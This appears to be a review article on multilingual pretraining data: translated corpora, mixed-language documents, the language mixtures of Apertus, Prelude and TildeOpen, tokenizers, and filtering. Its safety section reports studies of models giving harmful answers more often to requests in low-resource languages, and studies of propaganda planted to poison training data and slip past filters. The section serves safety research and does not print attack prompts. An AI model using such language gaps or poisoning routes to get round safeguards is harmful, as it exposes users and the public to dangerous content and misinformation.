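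Translations of random pages improved the scores only slightly, while translations of selected pages improved them by 5.1% on average. Most of the gain therefore depends on what the developer translates, which supports the suspicion that much of MultiSynt/MT's advantage comes from its source text.

DatologyAI's full curation for each language did considerably better than either kind of translation. The company recommends translation as one part of that curation, so this result doesn't show that native text alone is enough.

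Scoring pages before translating them is safer than scoring them afterwards. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia translated web pages from nine languages into English and then ran its English quality classifiers on the result. The developers noticed only after training had begun that some uninformative pages, such as advertisements and everyday conversations, were getting high scores. This may be because translation turns sloppy text into tidy standard English. MultiSynt/MT avoids this error because the classifiers scored the English originals.

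### Adding native text to translated text

The best evidence on smaller languages comes from an earlier paper by Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data*. They translated 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu into nine languages, one sentence at a time, with a small version of NLLB-200. They trained TransWebLLM, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, on 1.5 trillion tokens of the English and translated text.

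On tests of understanding and reasoning, TransWebLLM averaged 43.8% over the nine languages, the same as Google's Gemma model with 2.6 billion parameters. It did especially well against Gemma in Swahili (44.4% to 40.2%) and Welsh (38.7% to 32.3%), while Gemma led by about four points in French and Spanish. This pattern is roughly what we'd expect if translation mainly makes up for missing text, though Gemma's developers were not targeting Welsh.

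Wang and colleagues then continued training for 90 billion tokens, half of them ordinary web text, nearly all in its original language.

| Test | Translated text only (%) | After adding web text (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding and reasoning, nine languages | 43.8 | 44.8 |
| French grammar | 67.2 | 73.1 |
| French vocabulary | 63.0 | 76.5 |
| Reasoning about Indonesian daily life | 48.8 | 57.6 |

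The first row hardly changes, but the others improve a lot. Before the change, TransWebLLM had the lowest French grammar score of the eight models tested, and it did no better than guessing on the Indonesian questions, which native speakers wrote with two answer choices each. The new web text made up only 3% of all training. No comparison run used another 90 billion tokens of translations instead, but the model had already trained on 1.5 trillion, so adding more would probably not have produced gains this large. A modest amount of native text seems to correct much of the weakness caused by training on translations, at least when it is added late in training.

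Hugging Face translated in the other direction to make FineTranslations, using Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to translate FineWeb2 text from more than 500 languages into English. The result has over a trillion tokens, according to InfoQ's *Hugging Face Releases FineTranslations, a Trillion-Token Multilingual Parallel Text Dataset* (2026). The team left out languages in which most of the text came from the Bible or Wikipedia.

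FineTranslations is mainly intended for training better translation systems, especially from English into smaller languages. A system trained on MultiSynt/MT to write Icelandic would learn from machine-translated Icelandic, whereas FineTranslations pairs original Icelandic web text with a synthetic English translation. Hugging Face also reports that models trained on the English side performed about as well as models trained on FineWeb. The English side could therefore bring knowledge from other languages into English training data, though it adds no new text in those languages.

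### Documents that mix languages

Web corpora contain some translated text even without machine translation. A thesis may have abstracts in two languages, and a holiday rental listing may have descriptions in both French and English. Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, measured what such documents contribute by removing them.

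They combined 60 billion tokens of English with 60 billion of French, German or Spanish. A language identifier labelled every sentence, and a document became a candidate if as little as one or two percent of its text was in the other language. About 5% of the corpus met this condition. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, then checked the candidates, which left about 2%, and sorted them into three groups:

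- Parallel documents (14%) give the same content in both languages.
- Code-switching documents (72%) move between languages without translating, as in a forum thread or an article with foreign quotations.
- Miscellaneous documents (14%) combine unrelated text, such as an English article with a French notice about Flash Player.

For each language pair, Shao and colleagues trained four models with 1.35 billion parameters each. They trained one on the full corpus, one on the corpus without mixed documents, and the other two on that reduced corpus plus either the parallel or the code-switching documents. The scores below are BLEU scores, which measure how closely a translation's wording matches a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

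| Direction | Full corpus | No mixed documents | Parallel returned | Code-switching returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 16.2 | 5.0 | 17.0 | 4.6 |
| German to English | 24.6 | 14.5 | 21.3 | 14.9 |
| English to Spanish | 17.7 | 6.6 | 17.3 | 11.4 |
| Spanish to English | 21.4 | 8.3 | 20.1 | 16.0 |
| English to French | 25.4 | 12.1 | 22.7 | 17.4 |
| French to English | 28.6 | 15.3 | 28.8 | 18.7 |
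| Average | 22.3 | 10.3 | 21.2 | 13.8 |

Removing 2% of the corpus cut translation scores by more than half. Returning the parallel documents, only about 0.3% of the corpus, restored almost all of the loss. (The published averages for the last three columns are 9.8, 20.2 and 12.4, which don't match the scores for the six directions, but the conclusion is the same.)

Code-switching documents recovered about half of the loss in Spanish and about a third in French. Shao and colleagues describe the contribution of these documents as minimal, which is true for German but not for the other two languages. Some of the documents may contain short translations, such as a foreign quotation followed by its meaning.

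The models trained without mixed documents failed at translation in two ways. When asked to translate into German, they wrote German in only 44% of cases, compared with 87% for models trained on the full corpus, and otherwise mostly repeated the English. When they did write German, they scored 7.7, compared with 17.4, and often lost details such as "immediately". Brief further training on translation examples might well fix the first problem, but the second suggests that the models had learned fewer exact word equivalents.

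Measurements inside the models support this. In a middle layer, a sentence's representation was closest to that of its own translation in 92.5% of cases without mixed documents and 93.7% with them. For single words, the figure fell from 68.7% to 55.1%.

Other abilities changed much less. On one test in which the text and the question are in different languages, the score fell from 30.4 to 27.5, while on another it rose from 21.7 to 23.2. Spanish HellaSwag stayed at 38.6%, and German HellaSwag went from 34.8% to 35.0%. Some scores moved by up to five points, but in both directions, which is consistent with noise. Several scores were also close to chance, so those tests couldn't detect much harm. Still, the results make it unlikely that models need mixed documents to share general knowledge between French and English. They don't show whether the same holds for small languages or other scripts.

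Finnish provides a partial check because it is unrelated to English. For *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, Leino and Tiedemann (2026) trained four 1.4-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens of English and Finnish, with paired translations making up 0%, 1%, 2% or 5% of the data. By the end of training, the models' representations of the two languages were about equally similar in all four cases. The 0% model probably still saw some translations, because its web text came from FineWeb and FineWeb2, which contain the kind of documents that Shao and colleagues removed.

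Machine translation lets developers create parallel documents in any quantity. *How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) joined each English document in the translated data used for TransWebLLM to its French or Swahili translation. It compared this with the usual practice of treating the two as separate documents, and with switching from one method to the other for the last 20 billion of 120 billion tokens.

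| Training method | French and English understanding (%) | French–English BLEU | Swahili and English understanding (%) | Swahili–English BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 47.7 | 19.3 | 49.4 | 9.1 |
| Joined | 46.2 | 14.2 | 48.1 | 12.3 |
| Joined, then separate | 47.8 | 34.0 | 50.1 | 13.2 |
| Separate, then joined | 47.6 | 22.3 | 50.1 | 1.5 |

Training on joined documents and then on separate ones gave the best translations in both language pairs, with a very large gain for French. The gains in understanding are under one point and may not come from the joined documents at all. The models that switched methods also got a new learning-rate schedule ending in a gradual decay, which usually improves a model by itself, while the others kept their original schedule.

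Translation scores in models this small are also erratic. A model trained on joined French and English documents scored 0.2 BLEU after 80 billion tokens and 14.2 after 120 billion. Shao and colleagues' finding that parallel documents matter for translation is more reliable, because it holds in all six translation directions.

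## Complete mixtures of open models: Apertus, Prelude and TildeOpen

Most of the experiments described so far vary one choice and hold the rest fixed. The developer of a full-size model has to choose languages, filters, repetition and data order together, and usually gets only one attempt. The published mixtures for Apertus, Prelude and TildeOpen differ widely.

### Apertus: 1,811 languages in natural proportions

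*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes two models with 8 and 70 billion parameters from EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss national supercomputing centre. Both were trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 40% of them in languages other than English. Nearly all of the non-English text comes from FineWeb2.

Training ran in five stages. The shares below are calculated from the published size of each source, assuming that training drew on the sources in proportion to size.

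| Stage (70-billion model) | Tokens (trillion) | English web text | Other languages | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 56% | 41% | 2.7% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 4 | 58% | 39% | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 3 | 56% | 38% | 2.5% | 3.3% |
| 4 | 1.5 | 56% | 34% | 8.1% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 1.5 | 54% | 33% | 8.4% | 2.2% |
| Whole run | 15 | 56% | 38% | 3.7% | 1.3% |

The English share hardly changed, so almost all of the extra code and mathematics replaced text in other languages. The share of those languages is lowest at the end of training, when text may have the most influence on the finished model. DatologyAI instead raised the multilingual share from 5% to 20% in its ÜberWeb runs. Hernández-Cano and colleagues describe stage 4 as increasing both code and mathematics, but the share of mathematics fell because they replaced 260 billion tokens of mathematical web pages with a cleaner set of 15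 billion.

They chose the sources by finishing the training of partly trained models with 1.5 billion parameters, each on a different mixture for 100 billion tokens. Most trials combined 70% of a base mixture with 30% of a candidate dataset. The best candidate, DCLM-Edu, raised the average score from 44.7 to 45.4. All the candidates were English, so these trials provide no evidence for the 40% share.

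For 20 large languages, the team used the classifiers behind FineWeb2-HQ to keep the best third of the text in the first three stages and the best tenth in the last two. It had no such classifiers for the remaining languages, so it kept a random third of their text, and later a random tenth, to preserve the natural proportions between languages.

Apertus trained on only a sample of the available Welsh in each stage, which is strange because the text is scarce and the model could have trained on all of it several times. The more than 1,800 language-script pairs outside the 40 largest languages make up 2.4% of FineWeb2's documents, which would be about 0.9% of Apertus's training data if their documents are of average length. As in EPFL's 400-language runs with natural shares, the number of languages in the data is a poor guide to how many the model can use.

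### What it costs to honour opt-outs

Site owners can use robots.txt, a file of rules on their site, to ask crawlers to stay away. Corpus builders who respect these rules usually apply them only when crawling. A page saved in 2015 therefore stays in the corpus even if its owner has since blocked AI crawlers.

For Apertus, Hernández-Cano and colleagues applied robots.txt rules retroactively. They listed the million English and the million non-English domains that contributed the most text, and fetched each site's robots.txt as it stood in January 2025. If a site blocked any of the listed AI and web crawlers, which included those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Common Crawl, they removed its blocked content from every snapshot since 2013. They kept text from sites with no readable robots.txt.

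| Corpus | Before (trillion tokens) | After (trillion tokens) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (English) | 4.9 | 4.5 | about 8% |
| FineWeb2 (other languages) | 47 | 45 | about 4% |

They give no figures for individual languages, but report that the multilingual losses fall mainly on large European languages, which have text to spare. Honouring opt-outs therefore seems to affect small languages very little. But the token count could understate the loss in quality if the sites that opt out are better than average, as news publishers may well be. The method also misses opt-outs by sites outside the two lists.

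Website owners blocked OpenAI's crawler most often. It accounts for 82% of the English documents in the published counts of removed material. These counts seem to cover only a sample, since they are far too small to explain the loss of 400 billion tokens.

Apertus also trains with Goldfish loss, which limits how much text the model can recite and is a useful safeguard for a corpus that still contains duplicates. The loss skips about 2% of tokens, so the model never learns to predict them. A hash of the preceding 50 tokens determines which tokens to skip, so the gaps fall in the same places each time a passage recurs. In a test with books that the team had planted in the training data, the model did not learn to recite passages even after 128 repetitions.

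### Prelude: a small share of a large total

OpenEuroLLM, the European project that supported MultiSynt/MT, announced Prelude 9B on 2 December 2026. According to OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B*, the model trained on about 10 trillion tokens in 36 languages, with about 80% of the tokens in English and 20% in other languages. OpenEuroLLM's more detailed model card includes code and mathematics in the 80%, so the share of English text must be somewhat lower.

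A fifth of 10 trillion tokens is 2 trillion, an average of about 57 billion for each of the 35 languages besides English. That is a lot of text for a language like Estonian, but the project may have divided the tokens unevenly.

OpenEuroLLM has published the code, training logs, token counts per language, and benchmark comparisons with similar models. It has not yet published the data for the final phase of training, but GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model’s training record* (2026) reports that the project is preparing it for release. This data matters because developers often save their best text for the final phase. In Prelude's schedule, the learning rate falls over the last fifth of training, or 2 trillion tokens.

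### TildeOpen: equal shares at the start and the end

TildeOpen has 30 billion parameters and covers 34 European languages. Its developer, the Latvian company Tilde, wanted it to work equally well in 17 of them, most of which are Baltic, Slavic or Finno-Ugric. Of its 2 trillion training tokens, 62% are in languages other than English, 20% are in English, 11% are code, 4% are translation pairs and 3% are mathematics.

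Bergmanis and colleagues repeated text in the smaller languages up to about 2.4 times. This brought eight of them to 26.1 billion tokens, the amount Swedish has without repetition. Ten others had too little text to reach that level.

| Language | Unique tokens (billion) | Passes | Tokens in training (billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 397.4 | 1 | 397.4 |
| German | 176.6 | 1 | 176.6 |
| Finnish | 38.0 | 1 | 38.0 |
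| Lithuanian | 18.0 | 1.45 | 26.1 |
| Latvian | 9.8 | 2.35 | 22.9 |
| Icelandic | 1.7 | 2.24 | 3.9 |
| Irish | 0.3 | 2.30 | 0.6 |

The result resembles UniMax with a low cap, applied only to the smaller languages. Bergmanis and colleagues acknowledge that research on repetition supports more passes over the data, but they wanted to keep some text for later work and to limit memorisation. In a test on 965 training documents, the model rarely continued a text the way the original did. One exception was an Estonian medical document that appeared three times in the Estonian data and twice among the translation pairs.

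More unusually, Tilde changed the language shares during training. Languages had equal shares in the first 150 billion tokens, roughly natural shares in the next 1.35 trillion, and equal shares again in the last 500 billion. The totals in the table cover the whole run, so the schedule affected when the model trained on each language but not how much data it saw.

The difference in timing is large for a middle-sized language such as Lithuanian. If text in the 34 languages had filled both equal-share phases, each language would have received about 19 billion tokens in them, which is almost three quarters of all the Lithuanian in training but only 5% of the English. Irish has too little text for an equal share, so the shares can't have been exactly equal.

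The finished model predicted text better than three other multilingual models of similar size in every language family tested. Its perplexity per character, a measure that allows comparison across tokenizers, was 7.8% lower than EuroLLM's in the Baltic languages and 13.8% lower than that of Google's Gemma 2. The other results are more mixed:

| Test | TildeOpen (30 billion) | EuroLLM preview (22 billion) | ALIA (40 billion) | Gemma 2 (27 billion) |
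|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar (MultiBLiMP) | 99.0 | 96.4 | 96.7 | 95.7 |
| Reading (Belebele) | 84.7 | 82.5 | 76.8 | 79.5 |
| National school exams | 66.6 | 62.5 | 62.7 | 71.2 |
| Translated MMLU | 59.9 | 59.3 | 60.7 | 69.3 |
| Translated ARC | 65.3 | 65.6 | 65.9 | 72.4 |

TildeOpen leads on grammar and reading, while Gemma 2 does clearly better on factual knowledge. Professional editors also marked errors in text generated by the models. In Latvian, they found fewer than one error per 100 words for TildeOpen, about three for EuroLLM and almost ten for Gemma 2. The samples were small, with two editors and a few thousand words per model and language, but a tenfold difference is large enough to take seriously.

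Bergmanis and colleagues credit the results in grammar and text prediction to their sampling strategy, which includes both the repetition and the schedule. They did not train a comparison model on the same text in a constant mixture. Foroutan and colleagues at EPFL did make such comparisons, and found that introducing languages in stages hardly changed the final loss outside English. TildeOpen's good results don't contradict this finding, since the amount of Latvian and Lithuanian text alone could explain them.

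The EPFL result also leaves the question open for TildeOpen, because EPFL withheld languages completely at first, whereas Tilde only changed their shares. Tilde's last equal phase also overlapped with the final decrease in the learning rate, which could give the smaller languages more influence on the finished model. Finishing one partly trained model twice, once with equal shares and once with natural ones, would test this with little compute.

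Other developers change the quality of the text during training more than they change the balance of languages. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) describes a classifier that sorted the non-English web text into three tiers, one for each training phase, with the best text last. For English, the team abandoned this approach and used the best FineWeb-Edu pages from the beginning.

### How the reported shares compare

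Meta, Hugging Face and Liquid AI reported multilingual shares for Llama 3, SmolLM3 and LFM2.5. The figure for EuroLLM comes from Bergmanis and colleagues. *Teuken-7B-Base & Teuken-7B-Instruct* (2024) describes a European model whose developers reduced the share of English and raised the share of every other language. The last column shows each share multiplied by the length of training.

| Model | Date | Training tokens (trillion) | Non-English share | Non-English tokens (trillion) |
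|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 2024 | 15 | 8% | 1.2 |
| Teuken | 2024 | 6 | up to 58% | up to 3.5 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 2025 | 4 | about 50% | 2 |
| SmolLM3 | 2025 | 11 | 12% | 1.3 |
| Apertus | 2025 | 15 | about 40% | 6 |
| LFM2.5 | 2026 | 28 | 20% | 5.6 |
| Trinity Large | 2026 | 17 | about 8% | 1.4 |
| TildeOpen | March 2026 | 2 | 62% | 1.2 |
| Prelude 9B | December 2026 | 10 | about 20% | 2 |

TildeOpen's share of non-English text is almost eight times Llama 3's, yet the two models were trained on about the same amount of it. A share reflects a developer's priorities but is a poor guide to how much text in a language the model was trained on. The definitions also differ, since most of these models' totals include code and the Teuken figure covers everything that isn't English.

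The table leaves out the most widely used models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish the language shares of their leading models. *EuroLLM-22B* criticises developers who release a model's weights but little information about its data, and its examples include Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen.

### Why the tokenizer belongs to the mixture

All of these shares are measured in tokens, so they depend on how the tokenizer splits each language. *Equity with Efficiency* compares four ways of splitting text into tokens in English and ten other languages used in Southeast Asia, including Burmese, Khmer, Lao, Tamil and Thai. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with each method on the same 203 gigabytes of text, almost 90% of it English.

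- Ordinary byte-pair encoding favours English, the most common language in the sample.
- Parity-aware byte-pair encoding chooses each merge to help the language that the tokenizer currently compresses worst. It needs translated sentences to make that comparison.
- MYTE gives short codes to meaningful word parts, such as stems and endings.
- The Byte Latent Transformer has no fixed vocabulary. A small model groups bytes into patches according to how predictable they are.

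The table gives each method's average tokenization premium over English. The Gini coefficient measures how unequal the token counts are across all 11 languages, with 0 meaning perfect equality.

| Method | Premium, Latin script | Premium, scripts such as Thai and Burmese | Gini coefficient | Tokens in the training text (billion) | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.30 | 2.18 | 0.220 | 72 | 68 |
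| Parity-aware | 1.26 | 1.22 | 0.028 | 82 | 87 |
| MYTE | 1.19 | 1.32 | 0.086 | 269 | 300 |
| Byte Latent Transformer | 2.36 | 3.38 | 0.212 | 42 | 160 |

If a developer gives Thai and Burmese a fixed share of training tokens, switching from the ordinary to the parity-aware tokenizer would fit about 1.8 times as much content, relative to English, into that share (2.18 divided by 1.22). This would change the balance of content much as raising their share by 80% would. A developer who sets the shares before choosing a tokenizer has therefore not yet fixed the balance between languages.

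Fairer token counts did not improve test scores. The model with the ordinary tokenizer averaged 52.9% on three multilingual tests, against 51.9% for the parity-aware one, and also scored higher on the three English tests. MYTE gave the best translations but took more than four times as long to train. The main benefit of the parity-aware tokenizer is that speakers of Burmese or Lao pay less for the same request and can fit more text into the model's input.

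The parity-aware tokenizer also produced 14% more tokens for the whole training text, presumably because it has fewer merges for English. That increase should shrink or disappear in a mixture with less English, so the best tokenizer also depends on the mixture.

Tilde kept adjusting its tokenizer's training sample until the same sentences took similar numbers of tokens in all 17 focus languages. English made up about 5% of that sample, compared with 20% of the model's training text. The Apertus team compared four existing tokenizers on 55 languages and chose Mistral's, which had the most equal token counts across them.

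OpenEuroLLM trained its own tokenizer for European languages, with about 262,000 entries. A large vocabulary can represent text in many languages with fewer tokens, but each entry needs its own parameters. In Prelude, the input and output embeddings take up 2.1 billion of the model's 9.1 billion parameters. The 8-billion-parameter Apertus model has a smaller vocabulary and uses about half as many parameters for its embeddings.

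### What the finished models' scores can show

Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested several of these models before instruction training, using the same software. INCLUDE tests regional knowledge in 44 languages.

| Model | Non-English share | MMLU in English | Global-MMLU | Difference | INCLUDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | about 40% | 61.6 | 55.3 | 6.3 | 54.8 |
| EuroLLM 9B | about 50% | 55.0 | 46.6 | 8.4 | 43.0 |
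| SmolLM3 3B | 12% | 59.7 | 48.5 | 11.2 | 39.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 63.4 | 52.1 | 11.3 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | undisclosed | 71.9 | 60.3 | 11.6 | 53.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B | very small | 60.5 | 41.1 | 19.4 | 33.8 |

The non-English share of a model's training data predicts its multilingual scores poorly. EuroLLM has one of the largest shares but scores below Llama 3.1, which trained on almost four times as many tokens. The share better predicts how much lower a model scores outside English than in English. This gap is smallest for Apertus and EuroLLM and by far the largest for OLMo 2. Apertus scores slightly higher than Qwen2.5 on INCLUDE, although it is 10 points behind in English.

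This pattern fits the idea that a larger share of non-English data narrows the gap between English and other languages, but a comparison of six models that differ in size, compute, tokenizer and filtering can't prove it. EuroLLM is also at a disadvantage because Global-MMLU includes languages it doesn't support. A weak model can show a small gap because its scores in English and other languages are both close to chance.

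Factors other than the data can matter a lot, as the two Apertus models show. They trained on nearly the same mixture, but the larger one scored 58.2 on Global-MMLU, only 2.9 points above the smaller. Between the 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, the score rose by 16.7 points. Hernández-Cano and colleagues suspect that they set the larger Apertus model's learning rate too low, which someone who saw only its scores might easily have mistaken for a problem with the data.

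Finished assistants also differ in how they were trained after pretraining. Bergmanis and colleagues removed this difference in one comparison by fine-tuning TildeOpen and the EuroLLM preview on the same translation examples. TildeOpen scored 0.834 on an automatic measure of translation quality, compared with 0.825 for EuroLLM, and scored higher when translating from each of the six source languages. It had used about a third less pretraining compute, but it has 30 billion parameters to EuroLLM's 22 billion and a tokenizer designed for these languages. Isolating the effect of the data mixture would require training a second TildeOpen that differed only in its language shares, and training the first took 1.5 million GPU-hours.

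## Safety: harmful text, filters and weaker protection in some languages

The benchmarks that developers use to compare data mixtures mostly measure knowledge, reasoning and grammar. A model can do well on all of them and still give a Hausa speaker dangerous advice that it would refuse to give in English. Pretraining data could contribute to this in two ways. A model trained on little Hausa text may fail to apply its safety training to Hausa requests, which a developer would address by adding more Hausa text. A model trained on a lot of harmful text in any language may reproduce it, so a developer would remove that text from the data.

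### Harmful answers in different languages

After pretraining, developers teach models to refuse harmful requests, mostly with English examples. Early tests found that the refusals carried over badly to other languages. In *All Languages Matter* (2023), four widely used models gave unsafe answers more often in every other language tested than in English. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Deng and colleagues, in which prompts in low-resource languages were about three times as likely to draw harmful answers as prompts in high-resource ones, even when users had no bad intent.

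Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, put the same harmful requests to GPT-4 in nine high-resource and nine low-resource languages. They sorted the answers into harmful, harmless and irrelevant, and left the irrelevant ones out of their main measure:

$$\text{harmful rate} = \frac{\text{harmful}}{\text{harmful} + \text{harmless}}.$$

Between 0% and 2% of GPT-4's relevant answers were harmful in the high-resource languages, compared with 25% to 38% in the low-resource ones. About a quarter of its answers in the low-resource languages were irrelevant, so about 22% of all its answers in those languages were harmful.

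GPT-4 is now an old model, and the gap has narrowed in at least some newer ones. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) reports that recent models rarely gave harmful answers in four low-resource languages. Within each model, the differences between languages were not statistically significant, although English always had the lowest rate of harmful answers.

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a literature review, concludes that safety is consistently weaker in languages with fewer resources. Part of its evidence comes from GPT-4, but it also cites a 2026 study of 12 Indic languages that found the same pattern. *IndicSafe* (2026) tested models in 12 South Asian languages and found that safety verdicts on the same prompt agreed across languages only 12.8% of the time. Some models also refused harmless requests in less common scripts.

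The 12.8% figure may be less bad than it sounds. If it counts only prompts with the same verdict in all 12 languages, and if departures from the usual verdict are independent, it would result from each language departing only about 16% of the time.

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) examined models' internal activations rather than their answers. Harmful requests in English produce a recognisable activation pattern, which the researchers use as a refusal signal. In most combinations of model and language, less than 10% of that signal remained when harmful requests were in Twi, Hausa, Amharic or Swahili. Literal translations and culturally adapted versions had almost the same internal representation. The researchers take this as evidence that the models represent the meaning of the requests but don't connect it to refusal.

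That last step is weak, because two sentences in a language the model barely knows might have similar representations just because they share the language. A weak English-style signal also doesn't prove a model will comply, so these findings don't contradict the low rates of harmful answers in newer models. But they suggest that refusals in these languages may be less dependable than the answers alone indicate.

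*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) points out that when a model has poor language skills, any test based on its written answers mixes safety failures with basic grammatical ones. It compares the probabilities of fixed answers instead. Better Hausa data could also make a model more dangerous in Hausa unless its safety training improves as well. If GPT-4 had understood every request in the low-resource languages, and had answered harmfully at the same rate as it did for the requests it understood, its share of harmful answers would have risen from 22% to about 30%.

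Developers can also add a guard model, a separate model that screens requests and answers. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, one recent guard model covers 17 languages and another covers 119, but much of their multilingual training data is machine-translated from English. A guard model learns little from such data about insults or threats that exist only in the local language.

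### Whether the gap begins in pretraining

Shen and colleagues argue that it does. They started from Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and tested it in five high-resource and five low-resource languages before and after safety training. For the training, they machine-translated English examples into the other languages. One version learned directly from good answers, and the other learned by reinforcement learning, in which a second model, called a reward model, scores the answers.

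| Version of Llama 2 | Harmful rate, high-resource languages (%) | Harmful rate, low-resource languages (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 77.4 | 80.4 | 3.0 |
| Trained on translated examples | 57.4 | 70.6 | 13.2 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 66.0 | 78.0 | 12.0 |
| Meta's own chat version | 35.6 | 57.0 | 21.4 |

The gap was small at first and widened during safety training, even though the researchers had balanced their own training data across languages. They conclude that Llama 2 had seen too little Hausa or Igbo in pretraining to benefit from safety examples in those languages. The reward model also did worse in low-resource languages, where it picked the better of two answers only 49.4% of the time, no better than guessing, compared with 63.3% in high-resource languages.

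Another plausible explanation is that the safety examples, though equal in number, were lower in quality in Hausa and Igbo than in Spanish, because the translation system was probably worse in those languages. That would also explain why the reward model failed.

A more direct test used ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with extra multilingual pretraining. After the same safety training, 68.2% of its responses in low-resource languages were harmful, compared with 70.6% for ordinary Llama 2. Shen and colleagues see this as a sign that more pretraining text helps. But the rate in high-resource languages also fell by 2.4 points, from 57.4% to 55.0%, so the gap between the two groups stayed the same.

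None of these studies varies a language's share of pretraining data and then measures safety in that language. It is therefore plausible but unproven that a small share makes a model less safe in that language. A proper test would take models that differ only in their share of one language, such as Swahili, give them identical safety training, and have native speakers write the requests and judge the answers.

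Evidence from models with a large non-English share doesn't yet settle the matter. Bergmanis and colleagues have not formally evaluated TildeOpen for safety or bias. They explain that most bias tests exist only in English and the main ones leave out Latvian, Lithuanian, Estonian and most Slavic languages. They also decided against translating the English tests, because a question about American racial stereotypes wouldn't measure prejudice in Latvia.

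### Word lists, site lists and toxicity classifiers

Two of the three main tools developers use to remove harmful text before training are word lists, which are the simplest, and site lists. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a German-first model whose developers used both. They dropped documents with too high a proportion of words from German and English lists of obscenities, and blocked all pages from addresses known for pornography, malware, phishing or fake news.

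Word lists exist for many languages, and one described in *Pretraining Language Models Using Translationese* (2024) covers 209. The list was also converted into Latin letters for filtering in 17 languages, since a list in Devanagari script would miss Hindi insults typed on a Latin keyboard.

These lists ignore context. In a collection of historical newspapers examined for *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024), the word "bitch" always meant a female dog or other animal. The lists used for mC4 led to similar mistakes in Chinese and Japanese. The errors also affect some groups more than others. *Toxicity of the Commons* cites work from 2021, including a study by Dodge and colleagues, which found that blocking pornographic content also removes text related to LGBTQ+ people and text in African American English. A model trained on the filtered data therefore has fewer examples of how these groups write.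 The lists also miss racist essays that contain no swear words.

A toxicity classifier scores the whole document, so it can in principle use context. The Apertus team trained one for each of nine languages: English, Chinese, French, German, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Spanish and Portuguese. The classifiers work like those behind FineWeb2-HQ. Most of the training examples had labels for five kinds of harm, such as racial bias and violence, and the team counted a text as toxic if it showed any of them. The team then removed the highest-scoring 5% of documents in each language.

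Removing a fixed 5% of pages is easy but arbitrary. If 1% of the Dutch pages are toxic, at least four fifths of the removed pages are harmless, and if 10% are toxic, at least half of the toxic pages remain. Apertus had no toxicity classifier for the more than 1,800 other language-script pairs in its data.

The team also exempted two English corpora, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Edu, from the filter because they had already passed a classifier for educational value. Judging by the published size of each source, they supplied roughly 60% of the English web text for the 70-billion-parameter model. The exemption is reasonable if educational pages are rarely toxic, but the team gives no measurements to show this.

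Toxicity filtering of this kind is no substitute for good safety training. On direct harmful requests in English from the HarmBench test, the two Apertus assistants gave harmful answers 10% and 16% of the time, compared with 3% and 5% for two EuroLLM assistants. The teams' later training differed, so the comparison is weak evidence of the filter's value.

### Filtering propaganda

Propaganda is harder to detect than abuse because it often looks like ordinary news. Bergmanis and colleagues were especially concerned about the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian sites that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to get them into the training data of language models. In an audit they cite, ten chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers.

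TildeOpen's developers first filtered the data in every language, removing sites that the European Union or national regulators had restricted and sites on public lists or their own. They still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining Russian text, so they sorted that text into 200 topics with a statistical method that groups documents by vocabulary. They then deleted the topics whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people, about 5% of the Russian documents.

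Bergmanis and colleagues justify the deletion on the grounds that Russian law punishes dissent on these subjects, so Russian pages about them are far more likely to express the state's view than pages in other languages. This is a serious argument, but deleting whole topics also removes independent journalism, memoirs and ordinary history, so the model learns about these subjects mainly from other languages. They acknowledge that they may have lost cultural nuance, but they haven't measured whether the finished model repeats less propaganda, which would be the obvious way to judge the trade-off.

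General filters offer only partial protection. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested how many pages with planted propaganda would pass the filters of a modern English pipeline. Rule-based filters let through 28.8%, language filters 40.4% and quality filters 47.1%. If each figure refers to the pages that reached that stage, about 5.5% passed all three. Deduplication made no difference. These filters check how a page is written, so a false claim in good English can pass them.

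### What removing harmful text does to a model

In an early experiment, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, 2023) trained models on the Pile after removing the documents that a toxicity classifier scored highest. Removing 9.2% of the data improved three measures of toxic output by 18% on average, but made the model about 1% worse at recognising toxic text.

Most of that 18% comes from a measure of bias towards particular groups, which has a wide margin of error. The other two measures fell by only 6% and 10%. On one of them, removing 2.6% of the data worked better than removing 9.2%, which suggests the results are quite noisy.

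Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether some toxic text could be useful. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed 20 billion or so tokens of C4, which is fairly clean, plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. The 4chan posts made up 0% to 25% of the total, and each model was trained twice.

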